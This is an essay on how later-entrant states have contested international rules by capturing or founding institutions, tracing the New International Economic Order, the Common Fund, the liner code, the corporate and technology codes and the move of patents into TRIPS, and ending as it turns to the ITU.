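# What counter-hegemonic standard-setting bodies achieved, and how AI safety networks might fare

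## What does it mean to contest international rules by building or capturing institutions?

The states that first need international rules for a technology or a trade usually write them. Governments that joined later, many of them former colonies, have tried to change these rules by passing programmes in the United Nations General Assembly, by voting as a bloc inside an existing agency, or by founding an agency of their own. Scholars who draw on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci call these efforts counter-hegemonic, while others treat them as ordinary bargaining between institutions.

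The telegraph is an early example. In 1865 European governments founded the International Telegraph Union, the ancestor of today's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), to agree on technical rules and tariffs. International telegraphy recognised only Roman letters and Arabic numerals. Chinese writing has no alphabet, so senders had to turn each character into four to six digits, and every digit cost more than a letter, as Jing Tsu recounts in *Kingdom of Characters* (2022), excerpted in Far Outliers' *Early Chinese Telegraph Codes* (2023). Digits cost more because they took longer to send in Morse code. The letter e was a single dot, which took one unit of time, while a digit needed five dots or dashes and took nine to nineteen units. Coding and converting a Chinese telegram of twenty-five words took at least half an hour, compared with about two minutes for a similar message in English.

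China stayed out of the Union by choice. According to *China Sends Delegate for the First Time*, a newspaper report published before the Union's Lisbon conference of 1908, the Chinese government had declined to join throughout its 26 years of telegraphic contact with the outside world because it considered its network too primitive to meet the obligations of membership. Its delegate to Lisbon would attend only unofficially. Chinese users thus lived under rules in which their government had no say. Wang Jingchun later devised a code of four Roman letters per character that would have replaced the digits, but the digits remained in use. *Far Outliers* gives a first-hand account of a clerk in a Chinese telegraph office in 1987–88 rewriting a short message, character by character, in groups of four numbers.

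China was in this case a *later entrant*, a state that joins a field after others have set its main rules. The *incumbents* are the states that wrote those rules or control the body that writes them. Most of the evidence here on how much later entrants have gained by contesting incumbents' rules comes from the New International Economic Order of the 1970s, the developing countries' coalition in the ITU, and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). China's later challenges to development banks and technical standards are a further case. The question has become pressing for artificial intelligence. Governments and public institutes have formed networks to develop tests for advanced AI systems and manage their risks, and in July 2026 a group of states signed the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Such coalitions could strengthen international AI safety standards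 or split them.

### Hegemony and its opponents

Gramsci used "hegemony" to mean rule in which consent predominates and force is held in reserve, a narrower sense than the domination it usually means in diplomacy. In notebooks written in a fascist prison between 1929 and 1935, the Italian Communist leader asked why revolution had succeeded in Russia and not in Western Europe. He answered that the ruling class in the West led largely by consent. It made concessions to workers and small owners, while churches, schools and newspapers formed habits and expectations that suited its rule. He borrowed Machiavelli's image of power as a centaur, half man and half beast, to describe the combination of consent and coercion.

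Robert Cox, a Canadian political scientist who had worked at the International Labour Organization, applied Gramsci's idea of hegemony to world politics in a 1983 essay, reissued as *Gramsci, hegemony and international relations* (2011). He admitted that Gramsci did not have "very much to say directly about international relations". For Cox, a state becomes hegemonic when it founds an order that most other states find compatible with their own interests. Britain did so between about 1845 and 1875, with doctrines (free trade, comparative advantage, the gold standard) that were framed as universal but served British interests. The United States did so between 1945 and 1965. Between these periods, powerful states still dominated, but without the consent of other states.

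Cox gave international organisations a large part in sustaining hegemony. They are products of the hegemonic order, their rules help it to expand, and they lend its norms legitimacy. They also recruit able people from poorer countries and absorb ideas that began as opposition. Self-reliance, for example, started as a call for poor countries to develop independently of the world economy, and ended as a name for welfare programmes, backed by international agencies, that helped villagers feed themselves and stay out of the cities. Cox compared hegemony to a pillow, which takes the blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to rest on. He therefore saw little value in capturing institutions. Even if Third World radicals controlled the international agencies, he argued, they would achieve nothing, because the agencies have no adequate base in popular politics. In his view, lasting change has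 to begin with new social alliances inside countries.

That argument sets a very high bar for success. A minister who wants a lower tariff or a reserved radio frequency may regard absorption as victory. The theory is also hard to disprove, because Cox can explain concessions as absorption and their absence as the strength of the hegemony. It is therefore more useful for asking who made a concession harmless than for measuring the concession's size.

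Balakrishnan Rajagopal, a scholar of law and development, brought the terms into international law. His 2006 article distinguished hegemonic from counter-hegemonic international law, in Gramsci's sense of the words, and argued that the Third World must rethink its past legal strategies, including its reliance on the language of human rights and development. His earlier book, *International Law from Below* (2003), approaches the law from the standpoint of Third World social movements. On that view, a coalition of governments is not automatically counter-hegemonic, because it may act only for rulers and not for the people burdened by the rules.

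Governments seldom use "hegemony" this way. The UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* (1974), a central text of the New International Economic Order, includes the pledge "No attempt to seek hegemony and spheres of influence". The UN General Assembly's *Inadmissibility of the policy of hegemonism in international relations* (1979) defines hegemonism as a policy of controlling, dominating and subjugating others. Chinese leaders accused the Soviet Union of hegemonism in this sense, which Cox preferred to call "domination". The coalitions described their own aims as equality and cooperation. Article 10 of the Charter gives all states a right to take part fully in world economic decisions through international organisations, "in accordance with their existing and evolving rules". These states wanted a say in the existing order as well as a different order. "Counter-hegemonic"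 is thus a scholar's term for the aim of replacing or revising rules that a dominant power has made to seem natural or neutral. The term fits IRENA rather badly, because Germany, a rich country, led its creation.

### How a standard acquires force

A standard is an agreed specification, test method or rule of conduct. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes it binding, but *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) classes standards as instruments of governance. Some of their force comes from voting. Most UN agencies give each state one vote, whereas the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank give large economies more votes. Cox noted that informal influence follows real power even where votes are equal. In some bodies governments do not vote at all. *State Influence and Technical Standards*, in the HKS Student Policy Review, notes that they have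 no set role in the groups that write the standards for web pages and USB plugs. A bloc of developing countries can carry almost any vote in the General Assembly but has no vote in an industry consortium.

Markets can make a standard binding in practice without a vote, because equipment is worth more when it works with everyone else's. Suppose two states each gain 1 from using the same standard, and the state whose design prevails gains 2 more because its firms already make the equipment and own the patents. If the two use incompatible designs, both get 0. Once the incumbent's design is in use, the later entrant gains 1 by adopting it and 0 by going alone, so it adopts. The incumbent has no reason to switch, since its gain would fall from 3 to 1 and it would have to pay for new equipment.

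Now suppose the later entrant could share a separate standard with other partners and gain some amount *w*. This is its *outside option*, the amount it gets if the parties reach no agreement. If *w* is below 1, its threat to leave is not credible. If *w* is above 1, it does better by leaving, and the incumbent, who would then lose all 3, has a reason to offer better terms. Much of the politics of rival institutions consists of attempts to raise *w* or to convince the incumbent that it is higher than it looks.

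A legislature can make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it in law. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. This role for international standards is recent. Until the 1980s, firms and national bodies did most standard-setting, and each country wrote its own standards (Mattli and Büthe 2003). *Setting International Standards*, the same paper, counts divergent national standards among the most important non-tariff barriers to trade, which is why exporters want international ones and care who drafts them.

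The drafters' advantage then reinforces itself. Their firms need not redesign anything, and those that hold patents on the standard collect licence fees that can fund further research, while foreign competitors must "adapt at hefty costs" (Campanella, 2023). An adaptation can also last a long time, as the Chinese telegraph code did. By the time Wang proposed his letters, clerks and codebooks already depended on the digits, so even a better design had to overcome established habits.

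### Two ways to challenge an institution

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) defines the term in its title by three conditions, none of which requires the existing rules to be hegemonic. An institution with a mission and established rules must already exist. A dissatisfied coalition, whose members may or may not belong to that institution, must shift its activity to another one. The second institution's rules or practices must conflict with the original ones or significantly modify them.

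The coalition can do this by *regime shifting*, which means taking the issue to an existing forum with a more favourable mandate or decision rules. Rich countries did so over patents. In the 1980s they wanted stronger protection, while developing countries in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each state had one vote, wanted weaker obligations for themselves. The rich countries moved the subject into trade negotiations, which produced the 1994 agreement on intellectual property known as TRIPS. Developing countries had to accept it or lose the benefits of tariff cuts, and members can enforce it through the WTO's dispute procedure. Powerful states, as well as weak ones, can therefore contest rules by using institutions. *Competitive regime creation* means founding a new institution, formal or informal, to challenge an existing one. Governments and campaigners who could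 not strengthen an older weapons convention did this when they negotiated the separate 1997 treaty banning land mines, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed.

A successful challenge adds to a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed hierarchy. The complex becomes fragmented only when several bodies issue incompatible rules or tests for the same thing.

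Morse and Keohane also lay out the conditions as a sequence. The coalition first fails to change the institution from within. If it has no outside option, the status quo persists. If it has one, the institution adjusts and no contest follows, provided the incumbents believe the coalition's threat to use that option and nobody can block reform. Contest becomes possible when the incumbents doubt the threat, or when veto players (states, secretariats or others able to stop a change) resist reform despite believing it.

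New organisations are therefore an unreliable measure of success. A coalition with a strong alternative may get its reform without building anything, and a new organisation may be a sign that persuasion failed. Its founders may still benefit later, because the expense of building a rival can prove their resolve, as Faude and Parizek's *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues.

Weak states have few outside options, and Morse and Keohane expect a coalition of mostly weak states to manage little more than a symbolic challenge at first, though they do not dismiss such challenges. After the IMF approved three loans to South Africa in 1976, the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution of disapproval. Restrictions on IMF lending to the apartheid state came years later, and Morse and Keohane say only that the resolution may have contributed.

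### Three unlike efforts and four tests

The New International Economic Order was a programme. The Economic Commission for Latin America's *Resolutions Adopted by the United Nations General Assembly* (1979) collects its main texts, all from 1974: a Declaration, a Programme of Action and the Charter. The campaign in the ITU was a voting coalition inside an existing agency, organised around the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc since 1964. IRENA, which 75 states founded in 2009, was a new agency, and Morse and Keohane use it as a leading example of competitive regime creation. They would exclude the ITU coalition, because they reserve their term for conflict "between, not within" institutions. But the two belong in one comparison, because a bloc that captures an agency's votes wants much the same things as a bloc that leaves to found its own.

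Of these three bodies, only the ITU writes technical standards in the strict sense. The General Assembly's texts set out principles for trade, investment and aid, and IRENA mainly gives governments analysis and advice. The ITU and China's work on technical standards are therefore the closest precedents for AI safety standards. The other two cases are more useful for understanding how coalitions form, what concessions they can win and how long they last.

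Efforts so different need a common yardstick, and four tests supply one.

| Test | What to look for | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption on paper | A recorded vote, a signed treaty, a number of ratifications | Speeches and declarations of intent |
| Change in the incumbents' rules | Amended texts, voting shares or budgets in the older institution, after the challenge and traceable to it | Reforms that the incumbents had already decided on |
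| Material gain for members | Money, frequencies, equipment, market access or trained staff that reach the members | Pledges without delivery |
| Durability | A rule or body still in use after its sponsors have lost office or interest | A surviving name or an idle secretariat |

Adoption is the easiest outcome to observe but the weakest evidence, since a majority can vote for a text that the states with the money ignore. Change in the incumbents' rules is the hardest to establish, because incumbents rarely admit to yielding. One unusually clear case is the UN Security Council's list of terrorism suspects, whose assets all states had to freeze. After European courts struck down the European Union's regulation applying the list to a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to hear appeals. Committee members had needed consensus to remove a name, but from 2011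 they needed consensus to keep one on the list if the ombudsperson recommended removal. By 2013, according to Morse and Keohane, 26 people had come off the list through this procedure and only three requests had failed. The dates, the texts and a senior court adviser's opinion all indicate that the court challenge caused these changes, but few of the coalitions of later entrants left evidence this clear.

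A result that looks secure may not last. In 1990 five organisations agreed to create a Children's Vaccine Initiative to push vaccines from research through to delivery. The World Health Organization at first resisted, then made the initiative a subordinate part of itself, let it languish, and announced its closure in 1999. The initiative was not counter-hegemonic, but Cox's pillow metaphor fits what happened to it. Its supporters regrouped outside the organisation with money from the Gates Foundation, and in 2000 founded the vaccine alliance GAVI, which lasted. Incumbents can also regain influence. WIPO, which had lost patent rule-making to trade negotiators, partly regained its place as a forum for new treaties once the WTO talks had stalled.

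## What did the New International Economic Order win, and why did most of it fail?

On 1 May 1974, at the end of a special session on raw materials and development, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles (resolution 3201) and a programme of action (resolution 3202) for a New International Economic Order (NIEO). Nobody demanded a vote, but several rich states registered strong reservations (Sauvant, *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, 2014). On 12 December the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions (United Nations, 1974). The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against. France, Italy, Japan and Canada were among the abstainers, so the states that did not support the Charter included the largest lenders, investors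 and aid donors. A year later the Assembly passed a resolution on implementing the Charter by 114 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (United Nations, *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on the Implementation of the Charter*, 1975). Fewer states voted against it, but none of the large economies had changed sides.

Developing countries complained partly that the economic system dated from a time when most of them "did not even exist as independent States", in the words of the United Nations' *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974). According to the Declaration, they had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income. They wanted control over their natural resources and over foreign firms on their territory, including the right to nationalise them. They also wanted the prices of their raw materials to keep a fair relation to the prices of the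 machinery they imported, tariff preferences without having to cut their own tariffs in return, and easier access to technology. The Charter's most provocative article said that a state that nationalised foreign property owed "appropriate compensation", and that its own courts would settle disputes under its own law. Western governments insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation under international law.

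In late 1973 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised the price of oil steeply, which made these demands look enforceable. Other commodity producers hoped to follow, and the American economist Fred Bergsten warned in *Foreign Policy* of "one, two, many OPECs". Most producers lacked OPEC's power to raise prices on their own, so they turned to international agreements (Kelegama 2014, *Gamani Corea and Commodity Price Stabilization*). Poor countries that imported oil sided with the exporters at the special session even though they were paying more for fuel.

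In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the oil exporters had raised their outside option, but the rest of the G77 had not. The others could benefit from OPEC's stronger position only while OPEC was willing to use it on their behalf, as it was for a time. At a 27-participant conference in Paris between 1975 and 1977, the exporters refused to discuss energy unless the rich countries also discussed raw materials, development and finance. The conference ended with a promise of a billion dollars in extra aid and agreement in principle on a fund to stabilise commodity prices. OPEC did not make oil supplies conditional on that promise.

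### Commodity prices and the Common Fund

The price fund was the centrepiece of the New International Economic Order. Its chief advocate was Gamani Corea, a Sri Lankan economist who headed the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) from 1974 to 1984. Tea, rubber and coconut made up over 90 per cent of Sri Lanka's exports, so a fall in their prices could upset the national budget. Corea's Integrated Programme for Commodities would have covered 18 products through agreements between producers and consumers. Many of these agreements would have relied on a buffer stock, a store of the commodity that a manager adds to when prices are low and sells from when they are high. The Common Fund would have lent the managers the money to buy.

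A buffer stock can smooth temporary price swings. Suppose its manager must keep tin at or above $10,000 a tonne. If a bad year leaves 5,000 tonnes unsold at that price, the manager buys them for $50 million and recovers the money, less storage costs, by selling in a good year. If the surplus persists because manufacturers have switched to aluminium, the manager spends another $50 million every year and never gets to sell. The plan's sponsors hoped to raise earnings over the long run, and Corea also wanted to index commodity prices to those of manufactured goods, which no buffer stock can do against a falling trend.

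Delegates took up the plan at UNCTAD's fourth conference, in Nairobi in May 1976. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed an International Resources Bank instead, to steer private investment into mining and other resource projects. Delegates rejected it by 33 votes to 31, according to the Common Fund for Commodities' published history. On the last day, the conference adopted Corea's programme as resolution 93 (IV).

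UNCTAD estimated that the fund needed about $6 billion, with $2 billion paid in by governments and $4 billion borrowed. Coffee, copper and sugar alone accounted for $3.4 billion. By the time negotiators adopted the agreement in June 1980, the buffer-stock account had $400 million. A separate account for research, marketing and diversification was to receive $70 million, plus a target of $280 million in voluntary gifts. In *U.N. commodity fund boycotted by poor* (January 1983), Madeley attributed this $750 million total, one eighth of the original request, to hard bargaining by rich countries, and reported that many poor countries had lost interest.

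The agreement needed 90 ratifications and was slow to meet several other conditions. When Amerasinghe's *The Common Fund for Commodities* analysed it, 108 states had signed and 61 had ratified. The United States never ratified. The fund was established on 19 June 1989, thirteen years after Nairobi. UNCTAD's announcement, reprinted by ICAC (2025), the intergovernmental cotton body, called the fund an institution "of major importance to international commodity trade". The treaty's preamble, in the British text published by the FCDO (1992), still referred to contributing to a New International Economic Order.

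By then the fund had almost nothing left to finance. In 1976 six commodity agreements, for tin, coffee, cocoa, sugar, wheat and olive oil, had contained provisions to support prices. The tin agreement had collapsed in 1985 because its stocks had grown too large, and coffee's export quotas were failing. Only the rubber and cocoa agreements still had working price provisions when the fund opened, and Corea compared it to a banker with hardly any clients. The Common Fund for Commodities says that its buffer-stock account never operated. Since 1991 the fund has instead spent about $245.7 million on 367 development projects, nearly all of it in grants, or some $7 million a year across dozens of countries. Australia, a founding member, gave notice of withdrawal in 1991, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement establishing the Common Fund for Commodities*. In 2014 the fund moved from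 grants towards loans and investments, and in September 2025 it launched an investment fund of more than $100 million for small firms.

Corea blamed the sequence of the negotiations. Commodity agreements stalled for lack of finance, but governments would not finance the fund until there were agreements for it to support, and the argument over the fund absorbed UNCTAD's energy. Commodity meetings rose from about 12 a year before 1976 to 44 in 1978, well over half of all UNCTAD meetings. Kelegama's account also supports a simpler explanation, that the producers disagreed among themselves over issues that more money would not have settled. India and Sri Lanka wanted export quotas for tea, while Kenya, which had invested heavily in new plantations, refused to freeze its share of the market. Chile did not support price provisions for copper, and Ivory Coast, a major producer, stayed out of the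 1980 cocoa agreement.

### Sharing cargo at sea

The liner code achieved more. Most scheduled shipping then ran through liner conferences, cartels of shipping companies that agreed freight rates and sailings on a given route. European companies dominated them, and a newly independent country might be unable to get its own line into one. The United Nations' *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences* (1974) was concluded on 6 April, a few weeks before the NIEO declaration. It gave the national lines of the two trading countries equal rights to the cargo that a conference carried between them. Lines from other countries could claim a significant part, such as a fifth. Shippers called this the 40-40-20 rule.

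Developing countries ratified the convention quickly, but it could not take effect until its parties held a minimum share of the world's liner tonnage, which developing countries lacked. It entered into force between 59 countries on 6 October 1983, according to Hansard (1983), the record of the British parliament. West Germany and the Netherlands had joined exactly six months earlier. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences* reproduces the reservations that they and other European Community members attached. Under these reservations, the cargo shares would not apply on routes between Community members, or on routes to other rich parties that reciprocated. When Britain joined in 1985, the responsible minister told parliament that countries wishing to reserve cargo could do so, while Britain kept commercial sharing among its own lines (Hansard, 1985).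 The established shipping countries thus supplied the tonnage the treaty needed and limited the cargo-sharing rule mostly to trade with poorer countries.

Developing countries made some gains. Some governments founded national shipping lines, and others set up offices to allocate cargo by the 40-40-20 formula. Many conferences, the cartels of shipping lines, began to negotiate directly with governments, a practice that Raghavan (1988), in *Shipping*, a report from Geneva on an UNCTAD review, describes as well established by then. The countries with strong lines and determined governments did best. In the same decade, however, companies outside the conferences took a growing share of the trade, and the cargo carried by many developing countries' lines fell substantially. The formula divided only the conferences' cargo, so it covered less and less of the trade.

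The European Union ended conferences' exemption from its competition law, and from 18 October 2008 it barred them from trade to and from its ports. Its member states could therefore no longer meet their obligations under the code, as the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1490/2007* (2007) acknowledges. Germany, Britain, Bulgaria, Denmark and, in 2020, Belgium left the convention. It remains in force for many states but now governs little on routes to Europe.

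### Three codes for companies

The General Assembly adopted one code for business, a group of principles on restrictive business practices dated 5 December 1980 and usually called the Set. It deals with price-fixing, market-sharing and abuses of a dominant position, and it is not binding. The first review conference, in 1985, ended without a compromise on strengthening it, according to SUNS (1985), a news service on trade negotiations. Governments have since left the text alone for fear of losing what it already contains, according to Sauvant, and the UNCTAD secretariat has instead used it to help countries write competition laws. The Set is still in use, and UNCTAD's *Report of the Ninth United Nations Conference to Review All Aspects* (2025) records a recommendation to hold the next review in 2030 and praise for two decades of voluntary peer reviews. It is hard to say how many competition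 laws the Set brought about, because many governments adopted such laws while liberalising their economies for other reasons.

The code on technology transfer failed over a more fundamental disagreement, which was whether it should be mandatory. When an American or European firm licensed a patent or a process, its contract often restricted the buyer, for example by requiring it to hand back any improvements it made or forbidding it to export. At UNCTAD's third conference, in Santiago in 1972, the G77 wanted a mandatory code against such clauses and the rich countries wanted a voluntary one, if any, according to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD III Santiago*. A draft by Pugwash, an international association of scientists, did not break the deadlock.

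The negotiators later listed 14 suspect practices but could not agree how to judge them. Under the "competition test", which the rich countries preferred, a clause is abusive if it harms competition in the market concerned. Under the G77's "development test", it is abusive if it holds back the buyer's country. If a parent company forbids its only subsidiary in Kenya to export, competition may not suffer, since the subsidiary would have competed only with its own parent, but Kenya loses export earnings and the chance to learn a foreign market. The talks broke down over such cases in June 1985. Negotiators had tentatively agreed to tolerate restrictions inside a corporation if these complied with the host country's laws and development policies, but G77 sources told Raghavan (1985), in *United Nations*, that the Netherlands, Britain and the United States would not accept this. Ten years later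 UNCTAD's secretary-general proposed suspending the negotiations.

The code on transnational corporations came much closer. In 1972 President Salvador Allende of Chile told the General Assembly how the American company ITT had interfered in his country's politics, and the scandal gave the UN a reason to act. It opened a Centre on Transnational Corporations in 1975, and a working group began drafting the code in 1977. Kissinger had spoken in favour of balanced principles, since an agreed code might soften criticism of American firms. By 1982 the group had fully agreed on two thirds of the code's 71 provisions, including those on taxation, disclosure, consumer protection and respect for host countries' development goals.

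The unresolved third of the code concerned how governments should treat the companies. The rich states wanted the code to confirm that international law set a minimum standard for foreign investors and gave them access to international arbitration. The G77 answered that it had played no part in making that law. Each side wanted strong enforcement only for the part that bound the other. In 1990 the Mexican chair, Miguel Marin-Bosch, wrote a text from wording that British and American delegates had suggested, but they rejected it. In March 1991 the US government told its embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations" and to approach officials responsible for investment rather than those who dealt with the UN. The instruction exploited a division within the developing countries' governments, whose finance ministries wanted investors more than a code. The UN formally ended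 the talks in 1993 and also dismantled the Centre, as Khan recounts in *United Nations and its Interface with Transnational Corporations*.

Rich states had meanwhile found a better way to protect their firms. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and an investor who feels wronged can usually take the host government to arbitration. Such treaties impose hardly any duties on the investor. Of those still in force in 2013, governments had concluded 371 by the end of the 1980s and 1,862 by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries signed them freely, although the treaties contained much of what the same countries had refused as a group in New York. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in 1998 that a poor country that signs attracts capital that would have gone to its neighbours, so each country has a reason to sign regardless of what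 the others do. Once all have signed, none has an advantage and all have given up the same powers. A bloc could have held out for better terms, but nothing stopped its members from dealing separately.

### Votes without the assets

The bloc had the votes to pass these instruments but needed the states that had voted no to make them work. The General Assembly could declare commodity prices unfair, but the Common Fund needed American and European capital and willing lenders. The liner code needed ships, and the technology code sought to regulate contracts that Western firms could refuse to sign.

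G77 members also had unequal stakes in the programme. Oil exporters no longer needed help with prices, and they placed much of their new wealth in Western banks, which lent it to oil-importing poor countries at floating interest rates. Rich states could easily treat members differently. In February 1975 the European Community signed the Lomé Convention with 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states, most of them former colonies. It gave them trade preferences and a scheme to compensate for falling commodity earnings, while most of Asia and Latin America got neither. The US Trade Act of 1974 excluded OPEC members from American tariff preferences. The G77 had also been divided by ideology at UNCTAD before the oil shock. The STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago* quotes an observer of the 1972 conference who saw a bloc split between governments that wanted more trade and aid and those that blamed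 imperialism for the gap between rich and poor.

The debt crisis turned these weaknesses into defeat. US interest rates rose to nearly 20 per cent around 1980, commodity prices fell in the recession that followed, and in August 1982 Mexico, itself an oil exporter, announced that it could not service its debts. Dozens of governments then had to borrow from the IMF and the World Bank, which asked them to cut spending, free prices and welcome foreign investors. Finance ministers negotiating these loans could hardly back a code to discipline the same investors. Private banks no longer wanted to finance commodity stocks. By July 1992, Farooq Sobhan, the Bangladeshi diplomat who chaired the last consultations on the corporate code, found that neither rich nor poor countries wanted to continue.

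The order of events leaves some doubt about how much the debt crisis explains. Britain elected Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and the United States elected Ronald Reagan in 1980, so the incumbent states turned to free markets before the crisis. The splits over tea and copper came earlier still. Debt therefore better explains why the coalition gave way so completely in the 1980s than why it had won so little by 1980.

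### Patents move to the trade talks

In intellectual property, the incumbents did more than wait for the coalition to weaken. The Paris Convention of 1883, which WIPO administers, requires countries to treat foreign inventors like their own nationals but otherwise leaves members wide freedom. A member could refuse to patent medicines, as Brazil did, or grant short patents. If a patent owner only imported the product, a member could also grant a local firm a compulsory licence, which is permission to use the invention without the owner's consent. Developing countries wanted to widen that power, above all by allowing exclusive compulsory licences, which would have shut even the patent's owner out of the local market for a time. They argued that no local firm would build a factory if the owner could undercut it with imports.

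In 1980 WIPO convened a conference to revise the Paris Convention, with further sessions in Nairobi in 1981 and Geneva in 1982 and 1984. At Nairobi most delegations were ready to accept a text that allowed exclusive licences in some circumstances, but the United States was not, and the conference never concluded. The G77 had come close to amending an incumbents' treaty, and American drug, software and film companies concluded that they should find another forum.

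They chose trade, where the United States had something to withhold. In 1984 Congress made weak protection of intellectual property a ground for trade sanctions. When Brazil refused to patent medicines, the United States imposed 100 per cent duties on some Brazilian exports in 1988 and lifted them after Brazil promised a new law. The United States, Europe and Japan also put intellectual property on the agenda of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that opened in 1986. India and Brazil objected that trade negotiators should deal at most with counterfeit goods and leave the standards to WIPO. They gave up this position in April 1989. Each faced sanctions on its own if it held out, and the round promised them better access for their textiles and farm products.

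The TRIPS agreement of April 1994 reversed the Paris campaign on almost every point. Members of the new WTO must grant patents in all fields of technology, including medicines, for at least twenty years from filing. Compulsory licences remain possible but must be non-exclusive, and members may not discriminate between locally made and imported products. UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) notes that TRIPS was the first multilateral convention to link intellectual property to trade rights. The agreement also settled the dispute over technology contracts by letting members act against licensing terms that have an adverse effect on competition, the test that the G77 had resisted for a decade. UNCTAD, which had sponsored the code, concluded that this ended the debate.

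Poor countries won delays until 2000 for most obligations, and until 2005 for medicine patents in countries that had not previously granted them. They also kept the right to judge which licensing terms harm competition. In 2001, during the AIDS epidemic, they won a declaration from trade ministers confirming that they could use compulsory licences to protect public health. These concessions limited a rule that others had written, and fell far short of the rule poor countries had sought at Nairobi.

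### Krasner, Gilman and the defence of the programme

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, argued in *Structural Conflict* (1985) that the NIEO was about control as much as wealth. Most developing states had narrow economies and weak administrations, so a fall in the price of one export could destabilise a government. They therefore preferred regimes in which public authorities, rather than markets, allocated resources, because these were more predictable. One-state-one-vote institutions and the relative decline of American power gave them the chance to press for such regimes. Krasner saw the NIEO as an attempt to change the existing rules, rather than to win a larger share under them. He expected the conflict to persist because it arose from these states' weakness, which no feasible amount of aid would remove.

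The technology talks fit his account well. The G77 preferred no code to one that exempted dealings inside a corporation, and a coalition interested only in money would probably have taken the weaker text. The investment treaties fit it less well, because the same states signed thousands of them, giving up powers over foreign firms when they thought that capital would follow. These states may have wanted control but put their immediate need for dollars first.

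In "The New International Economic Order: A Reintroduction" (*Humanity*, 2015), the historian Nils Gilman treated the programme as a serious political project with a chance of success, whose supporters Northern governments deliberately divided and outlasted. He also found that its ideas had outlived it, most visibly in the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries bear heavier duties in climate policy. That principle is in a binding treaty, the UN climate convention of 1992, which supports his claim. But the programme's influence is hard to trace, because poor countries would probably have demanded lighter duties on climate change without the resolutions of 1974.

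Adom Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) defended the programme as a matter of justice. In her reading, leaders such as Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica wanted to extend the redistribution of a welfare state to relations between countries, because political independence meant little within an unequal economy. Around the programme's fiftieth anniversary, the Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties and movements, campaigned for a new NIEO. It held a congress in Havana in January 2023 and later published a programme of action that relied less on UN resolutions than on joint action by Southern governments over their debts and raw materials. The General Assembly still passes resolutions entitled *Towards a New International Economic Order*, with about fifty countries, mostly rich ones, voting against.

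Critics at the time argued that steadier prices would do less for poor countries than higher productivity or a wider range of exports, and that rich countries export many commodities too. Corea replied that UNCTAD had left out grain and other products that came mainly from rich exporters, and that the rich states, which spent $125–150 billion a year on farm subsidies, could not credibly defend free markets. His reply exposes a double standard but does not show that buffer stocks would have worked.

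The dispute is partly about which results to count. The programme failed by its own aims, and neither Gilman nor Getachew denies it. The four tests give a more detailed picture if they include one concession made outside UNCTAD. In 1979 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, adopted the Enabling Clause, which permanently allows rich countries to give developing countries lower tariffs without asking for cuts in return. The 1974 declaration had asked for this. But the demand dated back to UNCTAD's conferences of the 1960s, and a temporary waiver had been in place since 1971, so the NIEO can be credited at most with making the arrangement permanent.

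| Instrument | Adoption on paper | Change in incumbents' rules | Material gain | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and Charter, 1974 | Large majorities, main investors opposed | None directly | None directly | Still cited, never enforced |
| Common Fund | In force 1989, without the United States | None | About $246 million in projects, no price support | Survives with a different purpose |
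| Liner code | In force 1983, with European reservations | Conferences dealt more with governments | Some national lines and cargo, eroding in the 1980s | Inoperative in EU trade since 2008 |
| Restrictive practices Set, 1980 | Adopted, voluntary | None binding | Help with competition laws | In use, next review 2030 |
| Technology code | Never | TRIPS adopted the opposing test | None | Talks lapsed in the 1990s |
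| Corporate code | Never | Indirect, through OECD guidelines | None directly | Ended 1993 |
| Tariff preferences | Enabling Clause, 1979 | Yes, though at the donor's discretion | Lower tariffs for chosen products and countries | Still in force |

The OECD, the rich countries' organisation, issued its guidelines for multinational companies in 1976, partly to give its members a common position before the UN talks began. The guidelines are voluntary, but they have a complaints procedure, and trade unions and campaigners brought about 300 cases between 2000 and 2013. Successive reviews have added subjects that were in the UN draft but not in the original guidelines. Some of the UN's corporate code therefore exists in a text that the rich countries wrote and can amend without the G77. Cox would have recognised this as absorption. The guidelines are still more useful than the UN code to a worker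 with a grievance against a foreign employer, because governments never adopted the code or the review procedure in its draft.

The Set has lasted because it doesn't require countries to open their markets or contribute money, and the Common Fund has lasted because it gave up price support. The Enabling Clause has lasted even though rich countries give up some protection under it. But each rich country decides how much to give up, and can withdraw a preference from any country that displeases it.

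## What did developing countries gain by voting together in the International Telecommunication Union?

The countries that passed the New International Economic Order could not make unwilling states lend money or license patents. They also held a majority in the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, where rich states had more reason to respect a vote they had lost. Transmitters on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals across a border, and satellites can do so across a continent, so a government that wants others to keep off its frequencies needs a rule that they also accept.

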